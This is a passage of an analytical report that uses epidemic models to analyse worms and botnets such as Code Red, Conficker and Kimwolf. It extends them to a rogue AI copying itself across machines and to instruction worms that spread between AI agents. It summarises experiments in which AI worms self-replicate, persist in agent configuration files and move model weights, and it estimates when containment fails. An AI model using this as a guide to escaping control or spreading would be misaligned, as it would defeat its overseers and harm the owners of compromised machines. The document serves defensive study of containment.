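A worm that never lost a machine would level off too, so the level stretch does not prove that SIS is the right model. The later falls are more informative. Antonakakis and colleagues think the drop after November is best explained by Deutsche Telekom patching its customers' routers. They suggest the drop was gradual because the routers may have needed a restart before the patch took effect. Over the whole period, three network operators in Latin America and Vietnam lost between 80% and 98.5% of their infected devices, and together they accounted for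 about 30% of the total decrease. The researchers take this as a sign that some operators had acted against Mirai. Restarts had been happening all along without bringing the numbers down.

### Saturation and burn-out

After an outbreak peaks, its course depends on what happens to infected hosts. The table applies three models to the running example of 10 million hosts, with β at 0.3 per day. In the second and third rows, infections last ten days on average, so R0 is 3.

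| After infection, a host | Model | Infected in the long run | Never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays infected | Random scanning | 10 million | none |
| loses the infection but stays susceptible | SIS | 6.7 million at any time | practically none |
| loses the infection and becomes immune | SIR | none | 0.6 million |

Susceptible depletion slows growth in all three cases, but infections then fall to zero only in the third. In the first, the outbreak stops growing because every host is infected, and they all stay infected.

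In most diseases, the patient's immune system both ends the infection and leaves immunity behind. An ordinary computer does neither by itself. The γ in a worm model covers restarts, clean-ups, reinstallations and scrapped machines, and few of these happen because of the infection unless somebody has noticed it. A rogue AI that ran out of machines to enter would stop growing, but it would keep running on the machines it had until someone removed it. If that person did not also close the way in, it could enter those machines again.

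### How many machines would have to be patched?

Patching could still protect unpatched machines indirectly, as vaccination protects the unvaccinated, if it kept the effective reproduction number below one. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies epidemic models to ransomware, uses that number for networks with partial protection. For a worm that scans at random,

R0 = scan rate × vulnerable share of addresses × time infected.

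Moore and colleagues observed that each machine with Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, or 40,000 an hour. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. If 359,000 of them were vulnerable, or one in 12,000, each infected machine should have found 3.3 victims an hour. The rate fitted to the outbreak was 1.8. The gap isn't surprising, since many of the vulnerable machines were office computers that people switched off at night. At 1.8 an hour, a machine that stays infected for 28 hours infects 50 others.

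An R0 of 50 is about three times that of measles, even though almost every attempt failed. At the measured rates, Code Red sent about 22,000 probes for each new victim. It could send that many because each probe was only 40 bytes, by Staniford and colleagues' estimate, so 22,000 of them come to less than a megabyte. A person with measles might meet a few dozen people in a day and would be very unlikely to infect anyone if only one person in 12,000 were susceptible. Scarcity of hosts is therefore weak protection against a program that can try so many addresses with so little data.

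With an R0 of 50, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. The next table shows what happens below that threshold if owners patch infected machines when they clean them.

| Machines patched beforehand | Effective reproduction number at the start | Unpatched machines infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | practically all |
| 50% | 25 | practically all |
| 90% | 5 | 99% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 89% |
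| 97% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 98% | 1 | almost none |

Patching the first 90% of machines does almost nothing for the unpatched ones except slow the outbreak. When half the machines are patched, K halves and the outbreak takes twice as long to double. By contrast, in the running example, where R0 was 3, immunising half the population cut everyone else's risk by more than a third. Owners eventually patched 64% of machines against Code Red, which would have left an effective reproduction number of 18.

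Small failures in patching also matter a great deal at this level. If restored backups and failed installations undo 3% of patches, the required coverage is 101% under the vaccine formula of Fine and colleagues, so patching every machine would not be enough. Moore and colleagues concluded from Code Red that stopping worms takes more than patching hosts.

Defenders can also reduce the other terms in the formula. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, modelled a worm's spread as a branching process, in which each infection produces a random number of others, and derived an automatic strategy for stopping a worm in its early stages. Limiting scanning can work because each machine then finds fewer vulnerable addresses. If one address in 12,000 is vulnerable, a machine that the network cuts off before it has tried 12,000 addresses infects fewer than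 one other on average. A machine infected with Code Red would have tried that many in 18 minutes.

### Walls between networks and very large files

The R0 of 50 holds only if every vulnerable machine is reachable from every other and making a copy takes almost no time. A rogue AI might not meet these conditions.

Real networks have internal barriers. If a firewall closes off a group of 20 vulnerable machines, an infected machine inside can infect at most 19 others, however fast it scans. Wider spread then depends on how often the infection crosses between groups. Barriers do little to protect a group once the infection is inside. Code Red II sent seven of every eight probes to addresses similar to its own, and Staniford and colleagues note that this let it spread very rapidly within an internal network once it was past the firewall.

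Guan and colleagues tested an AI-driven worm inside one such group, releasing it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm on average gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, in chains of up to seven generations. It could also exploit flaws made public after its model's training ended. But segmenting the network, isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials and patching would all break its routes.

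Copying time changes the formula for R0, because an AI that has to move its own weights may spend most of its time on the transfer, whereas Code Red spent nearly all its time searching. If the AI makes one attempt after another, R0 is the number of attempts it can make while a machine stays infected, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the Palisade experiment, Air and colleagues measured success rates between 6% and 33% for Qwen models, with up to an hour per attempt. Uploading 119 GB of weights over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours.

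| Time infected | Time per attempt | R0 at 6% success | R0 at 33% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 hour | 14 | 79 |
| 10 days | 13 hours | 1.1 | 6 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 1.4 | 8 |
| 1 day | 13 hours | 0.1 | 0.6 |

These figures favour the AI, because the researchers gave it a suitable target for every attempt. Large files alone do not bring R0 below one in either case at the median detection time of ten days. Slow copying matters most when defenders also find intruders quickly, and a half-day transfer gives them something to notice. On the figures in the table, patching could realistically reach the herd immunity threshold in some cases. An R0 of 1.4 requires patching only 29% of suitable machines, whereas an R0 of 14 requires patching 93%.

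A worm could avoid most of the copying by keeping the weights on a few powerful machines. In Guan and colleagues' design, infected machines with GPUs can run the model for other infected machines.

### When the host is an agent

Recent research also applies epidemic models to harmful instructions that spread between AI agents. The hosts in these models are agents or their sessions, which stay on the same machines after infection. Such an outbreak could enlarge a rogue population by recruiting agents that are already running, without taking over new compute.

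*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) describes a worm that spreads through OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that has more than 40,000 active installations. Messages from an infected agent lead another agent to add the worm's instructions to its own configuration file, which it loads at every start. In 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, the new agent kept the instructions, carried them out and passed them on. Restarting an infected device removed Mirai, but this worm's instructions were still in place after five restarts in all of another 90 trials.

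Zhang and colleagues then used an SIS model to project the spread among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per interaction cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at 95 to 97% of all agents, depending on the model the agents run. If operators clean half, it settles at 37 to 58%. At that higher rate, the infection dies out only when each agent has a single contact per cycle.

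The paper's conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent a widespread outbreak is a little too strong. Under its own equations, cleaning 67 to 81% of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak even if each agent had five contacts, although few operators could sustain that rate. The endemic levels also depend on the assumption that every cleaned agent is immediately susceptible again.

That assumption would fail if operators switched on OpenClaw's isolation mode when they cleaned an agent. The agent would then move to the removed group, as in the SIR model. Isolation mode discards changes to the configuration file, and the worm did not take hold in any trial with it on. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had it on.

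Restricting which commands an agent may run, a more familiar precaution, worked like a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission. It stopped all of the worm's harmful commands, but 75% of exposed agents still kept the worm's instructions and 70% passed them on, hardly fewer than without the restriction. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". They expect real outbreaks to be slower than their projections, because human users might notice odd requests and other messages would dilute the worm's.

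A second model, from *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), does include recovery but makes it temporary. It treats each agent session as a host. The infection is an unsafe plan in the text that the agent is working from, and the language model's weights stay the same. A session can be susceptible, exposed to the plan, infected or recovered, and recovered sessions include those that someone has isolated or reset. A reset session can become susceptible again, because clearing its text removes the plan but does not make the language model any better at rejecting it next time.

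In the simplest version of this model, R0 = d × q. Here d is the number of other sessions that receive the plan from one infected session before it recovers or someone contains it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. Wu and colleagues tested agents that took over tasks in which an unsafe action was already under way. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks. If q were 40%, R0 would stay below one only if d were below 2.5, and if q were 95%, d would have to be below about 1.05. The test is only a rough guide to q, because it used artificial histories and did not check whether the agents passed the plan on. Wu and colleagues did not measure d, which depends on how a given group of agents communicates and how quickly someone intervenes.

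## What happens when vulnerable machines keep arriving?

The SIR model assumes that no new hosts arrive during an outbreak. That is reasonable for Code Red, which did most of its spreading in a day. It is a poor assumption for a rogue AI that might keep running for years, because people constantly buy and throw away machines. If the new machines have the same flaw as the old ones, they refill the susceptible group.

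### Adding arrivals to the model

Suppose that owners retire a share m of all machines each day and replace each one with a new, susceptible machine. The total N stays the same, and the equations become:

dS/dt = m × N − β × I × S/N − m × S

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − γ × I − m × I

dR/dt = γ × I − m × R

The term m × N is the flow of new machines. The negative m terms are retirements, which reduce all three groups at the same rate. An infection now ends when someone cleans and patches the machine or its owner retires it, so it lasts 1/(γ + m) days on average, and R0 is β/(γ + m).

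At an endemic equilibrium the groups stop changing in size, so the left-hand sides are all zero. Setting the second equation to zero and dividing by I gives β × S/N = γ + m. With an asterisk for values at equilibrium, this means

S*/N = (γ + m)/β = 1/R0.

The susceptible share settles at the level where each infection causes exactly one more. Setting the first equation to zero gives

m × N − m × S* = β × I* × S*/N.

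The left-hand side is the number of machines that arrive each day minus the number that reach retirement without ever catching the infection. The right-hand side is the number of new infections. Dividing by N and replacing S*/N with 1/R0 gives m × (1 − 1/R0) = β × (I*/N)/R0, and therefore

I*/N = (m/β) × (R0 − 1).

In the running example of 10 million machines, β is 0.3 per day and infections last ten days. If owners replace their machines every five years on average, m is about 0.00055 per day and R0 is still almost 3. The formula then gives an infected share of 0.36%, so about 36,000 machines are infected at any given time, and this continues indefinitely.

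Owners buy about 5,500 machines a day. About 1,800 susceptible machines a day retire uninfected, which leaves 3,600 new infections a day, or 1.3 million a year. In seven years, the endemic infection reaches as many machines as the whole first outbreak did. But each infection lasts ten days, so only 36,000 machines are infected at any one time. If all of them were television boxes like those in Anthropic's experiment, they could run 2,400 copies of Gemma, at 15 boxes per copy.

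The number of infected machines depends heavily on how long infections last. If they lasted 100 days instead of ten and spread a tenth as fast, R0 would hardly change, but about 340,000 machines would be infected. If nobody ever cleaned a machine and β stayed at 0.3, 99.8% of machines would be infected. A rogue AI that owners don't notice would be closer to this case than to the first.

An infection might also die out before it reaches the equilibrium. The first outbreak leaves only about 6% of machines susceptible, and new arrivals take more than a year and a half to bring that share back to a third. Infections keep falling until then, and in the equations the number of infected machines drops below one within a year of the peak. The infection survives only if some machines stay infected far longer than average or somebody reintroduces it, and one or the other has often happened with computer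 malware.

### Protecting machines before sale

If manufacturers protect a share p of new machines, only (1 − p) × m × N susceptible machines arrive each day. The susceptible share at equilibrium is still 1/R0, and the infected share becomes

I*/N = (m/β) × ((1 − p) × R0 − 1).

| New machines protected before sale | Vulnerable machines arriving per day | New infections per day | Infected at any time |
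|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5,500 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 50% | 2,700 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 60% | 2,200 | 350 | 3,500 |
| more than two thirds | under 1,800 | none | none |

Protecting half of new machines cuts infections by three quarters, because 1,800 susceptible machines still retire uninfected each day while only half as many vulnerable machines arrive. Once fewer than 1,800 vulnerable machines arrive each day, the infection can't replace itself and dies out. The share of new machines that must be protected to stop the infection is 1 − 1/R0, the same as the herd immunity threshold, so an infection with an R0 of 50 would persist unless manufacturers protected 98% of new machines.

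### Replacement and growth

When new vulnerable machines replace old ones, they refill the susceptible group without enlarging the population. When they add to the population instead, defenders also have to protect more machines, and how many more depends on how the infection finds its targets.

Suppose the running example grows from 10 million machines to 20 million. If each infected machine still makes the same number of contacts, R0 remains 3 and the threshold remains two thirds, but that is now 13.3 million machines instead of 6.7 million.

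A worm that scans random addresses also finds targets faster, because more of the addresses it tries belong to vulnerable machines. Its R0 doubles to 6, the threshold rises to 83%, and defenders have to protect 16.7 million machines. That is 10 million more than before, the same as the number of vulnerable machines added. Against this kind of attacker, defenders can leave the same number of machines unprotected however large the total. This limit equals the number of addresses divided by the number of probes one infected machine sends before someone cleans it. For Code Red, with an R0 of 50 and 359,000 vulnerable machines, the limit was about 7,200.

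For a rogue AI, the relevant growth is in machines able to run it. Some of that growth is in data-centre capacity that anyone can rent, and an AI would need money or stolen credentials to use it, rather than a security flaw.

### How fast would owners have to patch?

Machines that arrive with a flaw needn't keep it. Suppose that owners patch a share v of susceptible machines each day. Without any infection, the susceptible share would settle at m/(m + v), and an infection can't persist if that is below 1/R0. This gives a limit on the average wait for a patch:

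average wait < machine lifetime/(R0 − 1).

If machines last five years and R0 is 3, new machines would have to become immune within an average of two and a half years to maintain herd immunity. If R0 is 50, that average would have to be under 37 days.

The average is misleading if some machines never get the patch. When those machines make up more than 1/R0 of the population, patching the rest faster can't end the infection. That threshold is a third for an R0 of 3, but only 2% for an R0 of 50.

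Patching can take months. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in January 2009, two months after the Windows worm Conficker appeared and a few months after Microsoft released the patch, a third of all machines still lacked it. Automatic updates have since sped up patching on many computers, but attackers have also become faster. The Blaster worm of 2003 appeared 26 days after the patch for the flaw it used, while the security company TrendAI found in its 2025 data that botnets began using new flaws an average of 72 hours after disclosure. If owners patched at a steady rate and the average wait was 37 days, about half of machines would have the patch after 26 days, but only 8% after 72 hours.

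A device stays unpatched if nobody makes patches for it or it has no way to install them. This is true of many cheap connected devices, including the television boxes discussed below.

### Blaster and Conficker

The Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in its first week, with infections doubling about every nine minutes at the start. Within eight hours the number of active machines began to fall, and it halved about every 12 hours for the next four days before the decline stopped. On the busiest day of the outbreak, a monitor watching unused addresses, equal to one in every 256 on the internet, recorded scans from about 106,000 addresses. A year later, in August and September 2004, the daily peak was still 4,100 addresses, about 4% as many.

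Cleaning made little difference to this remainder. In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed the worm and installed the patch, and by the company's count it helped to clean 8 million computers that month, but the monitor recorded almost no change. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though the monitor probably missed many infections, since it detected no attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet.

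Of the blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses that contained the worm in 2004, 73% had shown no infection during the outbreak. Some computers had probably changed address, but 37% of much larger blocks, with 65,536 addresses each, had also shown none. The model with arrivals predicts this pattern, because new infections replace those that owners clean or switch off. But some of the newly infected machines could have been old ones that the worm had missed the first time.

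Conficker lasted longer, for a different reason. Asghari and colleagues studied nearly six years of records from servers that defenders had set up to receive its messages. Those defenders had cut most of the botnet off from its makers in early 2009, and the makers later abandoned it. The number of infected machines kept growing until about the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. The number then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving every year and a half. The decline was 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. In 2014 nearly a million machines were still infected.

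Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the total in April 2010 at well over 6 million. A fall of 37% a year from 6 million at the end of 2010 would leave about 1.1 million in September 2014, so the figures are reasonably consistent. Such counts are rough because one computer can appear under many addresses. Asghari and colleagues reduced this problem by counting addresses per hour when they compared countries.

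Conficker lasted more because infected machines were removed slowly than because new vulnerable ones arrived. It could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, so a growing share of new computers was immune. In many countries, the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the market share of XP and Vista. Owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their machines. In the model, however, every machine is equally likely to be retired.

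Six of the countries in the study had national clean-up campaigns: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These campaigns typically identified infected computers, notified internet providers and helped customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found that the campaigns had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how fast it declined. A statistical test of the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about half the time.

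With only six such countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its makers no longer controlled it. Two North American providers did contact their customers, but they said that some ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers. Finland, which had run a notification and clean-up system since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

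Ignoring an abandoned worm is risky because other attackers can probably enter the machines it infects. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker. Comparing the two day by day lowers the overlap to 6%, which is still high given how few internet users had either. A rogue AI looking for neglected machines might find these machines too.

### Kimwolf and machines that arrive vulnerable

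Anthropic's team based its estimate of computing capacity on Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of Android television boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* put the botnet's size at 1.8 million devices, and Synthient, another security company, counted more than 2 million. US prosecutors said only that it had infected over a million, in a statement reprinted by Alaska Native News. XLab had seen 2.7 million IP addresses but warned against treating each as a device, since home connections change address and people switch their boxes off.

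Many of these boxes were vulnerable when they left the factory. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, bought several of the models most common in the botnet and found that virtually all of them came with a debugging port open (Krebs on Security, 2026). Manufacturers need this port for testing, but anyone who can reach it can control the device. Synthient reported that at least 67% of devices in the whole botnet had the port open and required no login (The Hacker News, 2026).

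A home router normally blocks outsiders from reaching such a port. Kimwolf got around this through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections, often without the household's knowledge. The largest of these services, IPIDEA, advertised more than 100 million connections in a single week.

Defenders disrupted the botnet twice in December 2025 by taking down the internet domains its operators used to control it. After one recent takedown, Brundage watched it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version with back-up routes to its control servers.

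Closing off attackers' access to vulnerable devices did more. Brundage warned 11 proxy providers in December, and dozens eventually fixed the weakness. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) credits these fixes with helping to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. Google also dismantled much of IPIDEA's infrastructure, which left millions fewer devices open to attackers, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*.

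On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and control servers used by Kimwolf and three other botnets. The four botnets together comprised more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May. But even before the seizure, a rival botnet had taken over tens of thousands of Android television boxes and removed other malware from them, according to Nokia research published on 18 March and cited in FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026).

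None of these measures made a machine immune. In the epidemic model, the proxy fixes lowered β by keeping attackers away from vulnerable machines. Seizing servers cut the operators off from infected machines but left the ports open. The machines therefore remained vulnerable to the next attacker who found a way to reach them.

Some devices are already infected when their owners buy them. BADBOX 2.0, another botnet, compromised more than 10 million Android devices, some through pre-installed malware and others through apps downloaded during set-up (The Hacker News, *Google Sues 25 Chinese Entities Over BADBOX 2.0 Botnet*, 2025). In November 2026 Google and its partners shut down the servers behind XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google accuses the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, of building in the malware and selling access to criminals. Infobae's *Google desactivó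 una red de 1,3 millones de decodificadores de TV infectados* (2026) reports that TrendAI separately counted 1,472,554 devices across 206 models.

Shutting down the servers left the boxes infected. The malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage after a restart, so owners have to load clean system software or disconnect the box. Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, warns that criminals quickly switch to other ways of installing their software.

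Machines that arrive infected remove the threshold. If a share q of new machines arrives infected, the equation for I gains a term q × m × N, which does not depend on contagion. Suppose that 1% of new machines in the running example arrive infected, nobody cleans them, and they never infect another machine. In the long run, 1% of all machines, or 100,000, would be infected, even though R0 is zero.

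### When new machines are safer than old ones

Turnover helps defenders when new machines arrive protected. In 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, with an improved firewall that was on by default. A year later the company was finding few copies of the Blaster worm on computers with the update, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Most users of Service Pack 2 had also turned on automatic updates. But Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, so protection on newer systems had not yet ended the infection on older ones.

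Automatic updates also work on machines that people already own. Asghari and colleagues count them among the strongest tools available because, with other factors equal, Conficker infections per vulnerable user peaked 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates. People who use unlicensed software often turn updates off for fear that one will disable their copy of Windows.

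Turnover helps less when R0 is high. Suppose every machine in the running example is vulnerable today and every new machine from now on is protected. The vulnerable share falls below a third after about five and a half years, after which an infection with an R0 of 3 can no longer grow. With an R0 of 50, the vulnerable share has to fall below 2%, which takes almost 20 years. Both times are probably too short, since the owners of machines infected with Conficker were slow to replace them.

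Governments have begun to require that devices be protected when they are sold. The United Kingdom's rules for connected consumer products, in force since April 2024, ban default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device. Mirai relied on such passwords. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates, though they may choose the period. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. Its main obligations apply from December 2027.

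Manufacturers can get around such requirements, as XCPE shows. Google had certified the boxes, but its tests missed the malware because it loaded only after a buyer first switched the box on. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that Google has since tightened its firmware checks and banned Videostrong from making certified devices. Many of the boxes in Kimwolf had no certification, so a ban like this would not affect them, and online marketplaces sold them under changing, obscure brand names. If products like these make up more than a third of new machines, an infection with an R0 of 3 can persist however well other manufacturers protect theirs.

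## Do new exploits make protected machines susceptible again?

Influenza returns every winter partly because the virus keeps changing. People who have had flu keep their antibodies, but within a few years the circulating strains differ enough to get past them. Similarly, a patched machine can become susceptible again when an attacker finds an exploit for a different flaw. A new exploit can make millions of patched machines susceptible in a day, much faster than sales of new devices add susceptible machines.

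### Immunity that wears off

Epidemiologists model this with SIRS, in which hosts go from susceptible to infected to removed and then back to susceptible. If a share w of removed hosts loses immunity each day, immunity lasts 1/w days on average, and the equations are:

dS/dt = −β × I × S/N + w × R

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I − w × R

At an endemic equilibrium all three left-hand sides are zero. The second equation gives S*/N = γ/β = 1/R0, as in the earlier models. The third gives R* = (γ/w) × I*. The three groups add up to N, so I* + R* makes up the remaining share, 1 − 1/R0. Substituting for R* gives (I*/N) × (1 + γ/w) = 1 − 1/R0, and therefore

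I*/N = (1 − 1/R0) × w/(w + γ).

The first factor is the SIS level from the section on patching. The second is the share of non-susceptible hosts that are infected rather than immune, which grows as immunity gets shorter. The table applies the formula to the running example of 10 million machines, with an R0 of 3 and infections that last ten days.

| Average length of immunity | Infected share | Infected machines |
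|---|---|---|
| permanent (SIR) | none | none |
| 5 years | 0.36% | 36,000 |
| 180 days | 3.5% | 350,000 |
| 30 days | 17% | 1.7 million |
| none (SIS) | 67% | 6.7 million |

The five-year row matches the result for replacing every machine once in five years, because a machine that loses its immunity and a new machine without immunity have the same effect on the susceptible group. When immunity lasts 180 days, each machine is infected about once every 285 days, spending 180 of those days immune, 10 infected and 95 susceptible.

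### A whole group exposed at once

In the SIRS equations, machines lose immunity gradually, but a new exploit exposes every reachable machine with that flaw on the same day. After the first outbreak in the running example, 9.4 million machines are immune and 600,000 are still susceptible. If an exploit then works on half of the immune machines, the number of susceptible machines rises to 5.3 million and the effective reproduction number to 1.6. With immunity lasting 180 days, the SIRS model would take about four months to make as many machines susceptible.

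The second outbreak would infect another 3.4 million machines, with about 420,000 infected at its peak. If the exploit worked on all the immune machines, the first outbreak would repeat, with 3 million machines infected at its peak. An exploit that worked on fewer than 29% of the immune machines would cause no new outbreak, because the susceptible share would stay below a third. A defender who planned for the steady 3.5% in the table would be unprepared for the larger outbreaks and might overreact to the small ones.

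A virus also changes by chance. Most mutations don't help it, and one that evades immunity benefits only the descendants of the virus in which it arose. An AI can search for flaws deliberately, and one copy can pass what it finds to all the others. In the adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues, each copy posted the login details it found to a shared store, where any other copy could use them. So w depends partly on how much effort the population puts into searching, and a larger population can search more.

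### Many ways into one machine

An attacker that can choose its method needs only one that works. Suppose a machine has k possible ways in, such as software flaws, weak passwords and badly configured services, and each is open with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are closed is (1 − q)^k, so

probability that the machine is susceptible = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The table uses a q of 5%. The last column assumes an infection that would have an R0 of 3 if every machine were susceptible.

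| Ways in that the attacker can use | Susceptible machines | Effective reproduction number at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.7 |
| 9 | 37% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |

A worm with ten exploits can spread here, even though a worm with only one can't. Patching every machine against one of the ten exploits reduces the susceptible share only from 40% to 37%, because only 5% of machines are open to that exploit and more than a third of those are also open to another. The same patch would eliminate a worm that relied on that exploit alone.

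Defenders could still bring the effective reproduction number below one by closing three of the ten ways on every machine, which would leave 30% of machines susceptible. Reducing q from 5% to just under 4% for all ten through general upkeep would have about the same effect. With an R0 of 50, though, q would have to fall to 0.2%.

These results assume that flaws are independent, but they are correlated in at least two ways. One is that some owners neglect security in general. If a tenth of machines have a q of 41% and the rest have a q of 1%, the average is still 5%, but only 19% of machines are susceptible. Nearly all the neglected machines are open to several exploits, when the attacker needs only one. On average this puts the infection below the threshold, although it could still spread where neglected machines are close together.

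The other correlation is between machines, because so many use the same software. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) recall an older argument by the security researcher Dan Geer and his co-authors that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems put everyone at risk because so many machines shared the same flaws. In the extreme case, every machine is identical, and each of the ten ways is either open on all of them or closed on all of them. The susceptible share still averages 40% over time, but at any moment it is either 100% or zero, so the effective reproduction number is either 3 or zero. An AI that already has a few machines and can wait needs only one moment when all the others are susceptible to start spreading.

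### An AI worm that adapts to its target

The Toronto-led experiment by Guan and colleagues is the closest test so far of an attacker with many ways to break in. Their worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines in a week. It correctly identified 31.3 flaws per run, so when it failed, it was usually because it couldn't carry out an attack, not because it couldn't find a flaw.

Across all the runs, the worm made 954 attempts. It identified the flaw in 785, gained full control in 346 and started a working copy in 306, about a third of the total. But a machine that withstood one attempt gained no immunity, and other copies could try a different approach. Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's reach to these repeated attempts, since the model behind it was a small one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU and often made coding mistakes.

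Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, so copies on the other 28 relied on a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs instead of installing the model on each of the five. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up both the model and a new copy in 69% of 32 attempts. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore counts hosts, and far fewer copies could have survived on their own.

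Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm had access to published information about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Two of the flaws let a user with limited access take over a machine, and the worm succeeded against them in 70% of attempts. Its success rate on older flaws of the same type was 72%, so whether a flaw was new made little difference once a description was available.

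For such a worm, each public security notice works like a new variant, exposing machines until their owners install the patch, often weeks or months later. The worm did not discover any previously unknown flaws. Guan and colleagues argue that this was unnecessary because most real attacks use known flaws, unpatched systems and configuration errors.

The test network made spreading easier than it would be on most real networks. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring. The results measure how well the worm gets into vulnerable machines, but give little evidence of how it would find a few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones. Nobody removed copies or patched machines during a run, so the loss rate was close to zero. Without losses, the number of infected machines can't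 fall, so the experiment couldn't show whether a population of worms would sustain itself against defenders.

The spread slowed but had not clearly levelled off when the runs ended. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or 16 or 17 machines, and the average was 20.4 two days later. Growth was roughly linear at first, whereas Code Red's S-curve starts with accelerating growth. The spread probably slowed later because the easiest machines were infected early and each new copy faced harder ones. That is a kind of susceptible depletion, but a better model or another week might have infected more of the remaining machines. Guan and colleagues note that a worm this slow gives defenders more time than Code Red did, but they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten that time.

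### Do flaws run out?

If software contained a limited number of flaws, defenders could eventually fix most of them, and an adaptive attacker would run short of ways in. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether flaws are limited in this way. In Geer's terms, flaws may be sparse, so each repair makes software noticeably safer, or dense, so one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security".

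In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for signs that the stock of undiscovered software flaws was being depleted. If the stock is finite and people find flaws in random order, the rate of discovery should fall exponentially as fewer remain. Rescorla followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear downward trend in any. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of about two and a half years at best, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

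From this he drew an uncomfortable conclusion about publishing flaws. Let p be the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw anyway. C_priv is the damage while only that attacker's circle knows of it, and C_pub is the damage after everyone does. Publishing reduces the total expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 10%, the secret phase would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public one. Rescorla thought this unlikely, since few attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would expose it. Birger Toedtmann objected, in a mailing-list message that Rescorla quoted in June 2004, that the argument left out large-scale automated attacks. A small group working by hand can break into a limited number of machines, but a worm with a secret exploit could do most of its damage before anyone published the flaw. The objection is stronger for a rogue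 AI, which could find the flaw, write the exploit and use it to spread.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, reached a different result in 2006 with better data. They used the full record of changes to the code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to date each flaw. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws.

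Depletion was slow even there. The old flaws that were found had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and new code introduced the other 53 flaws. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were searching, so part of the fall might reflect waning interest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

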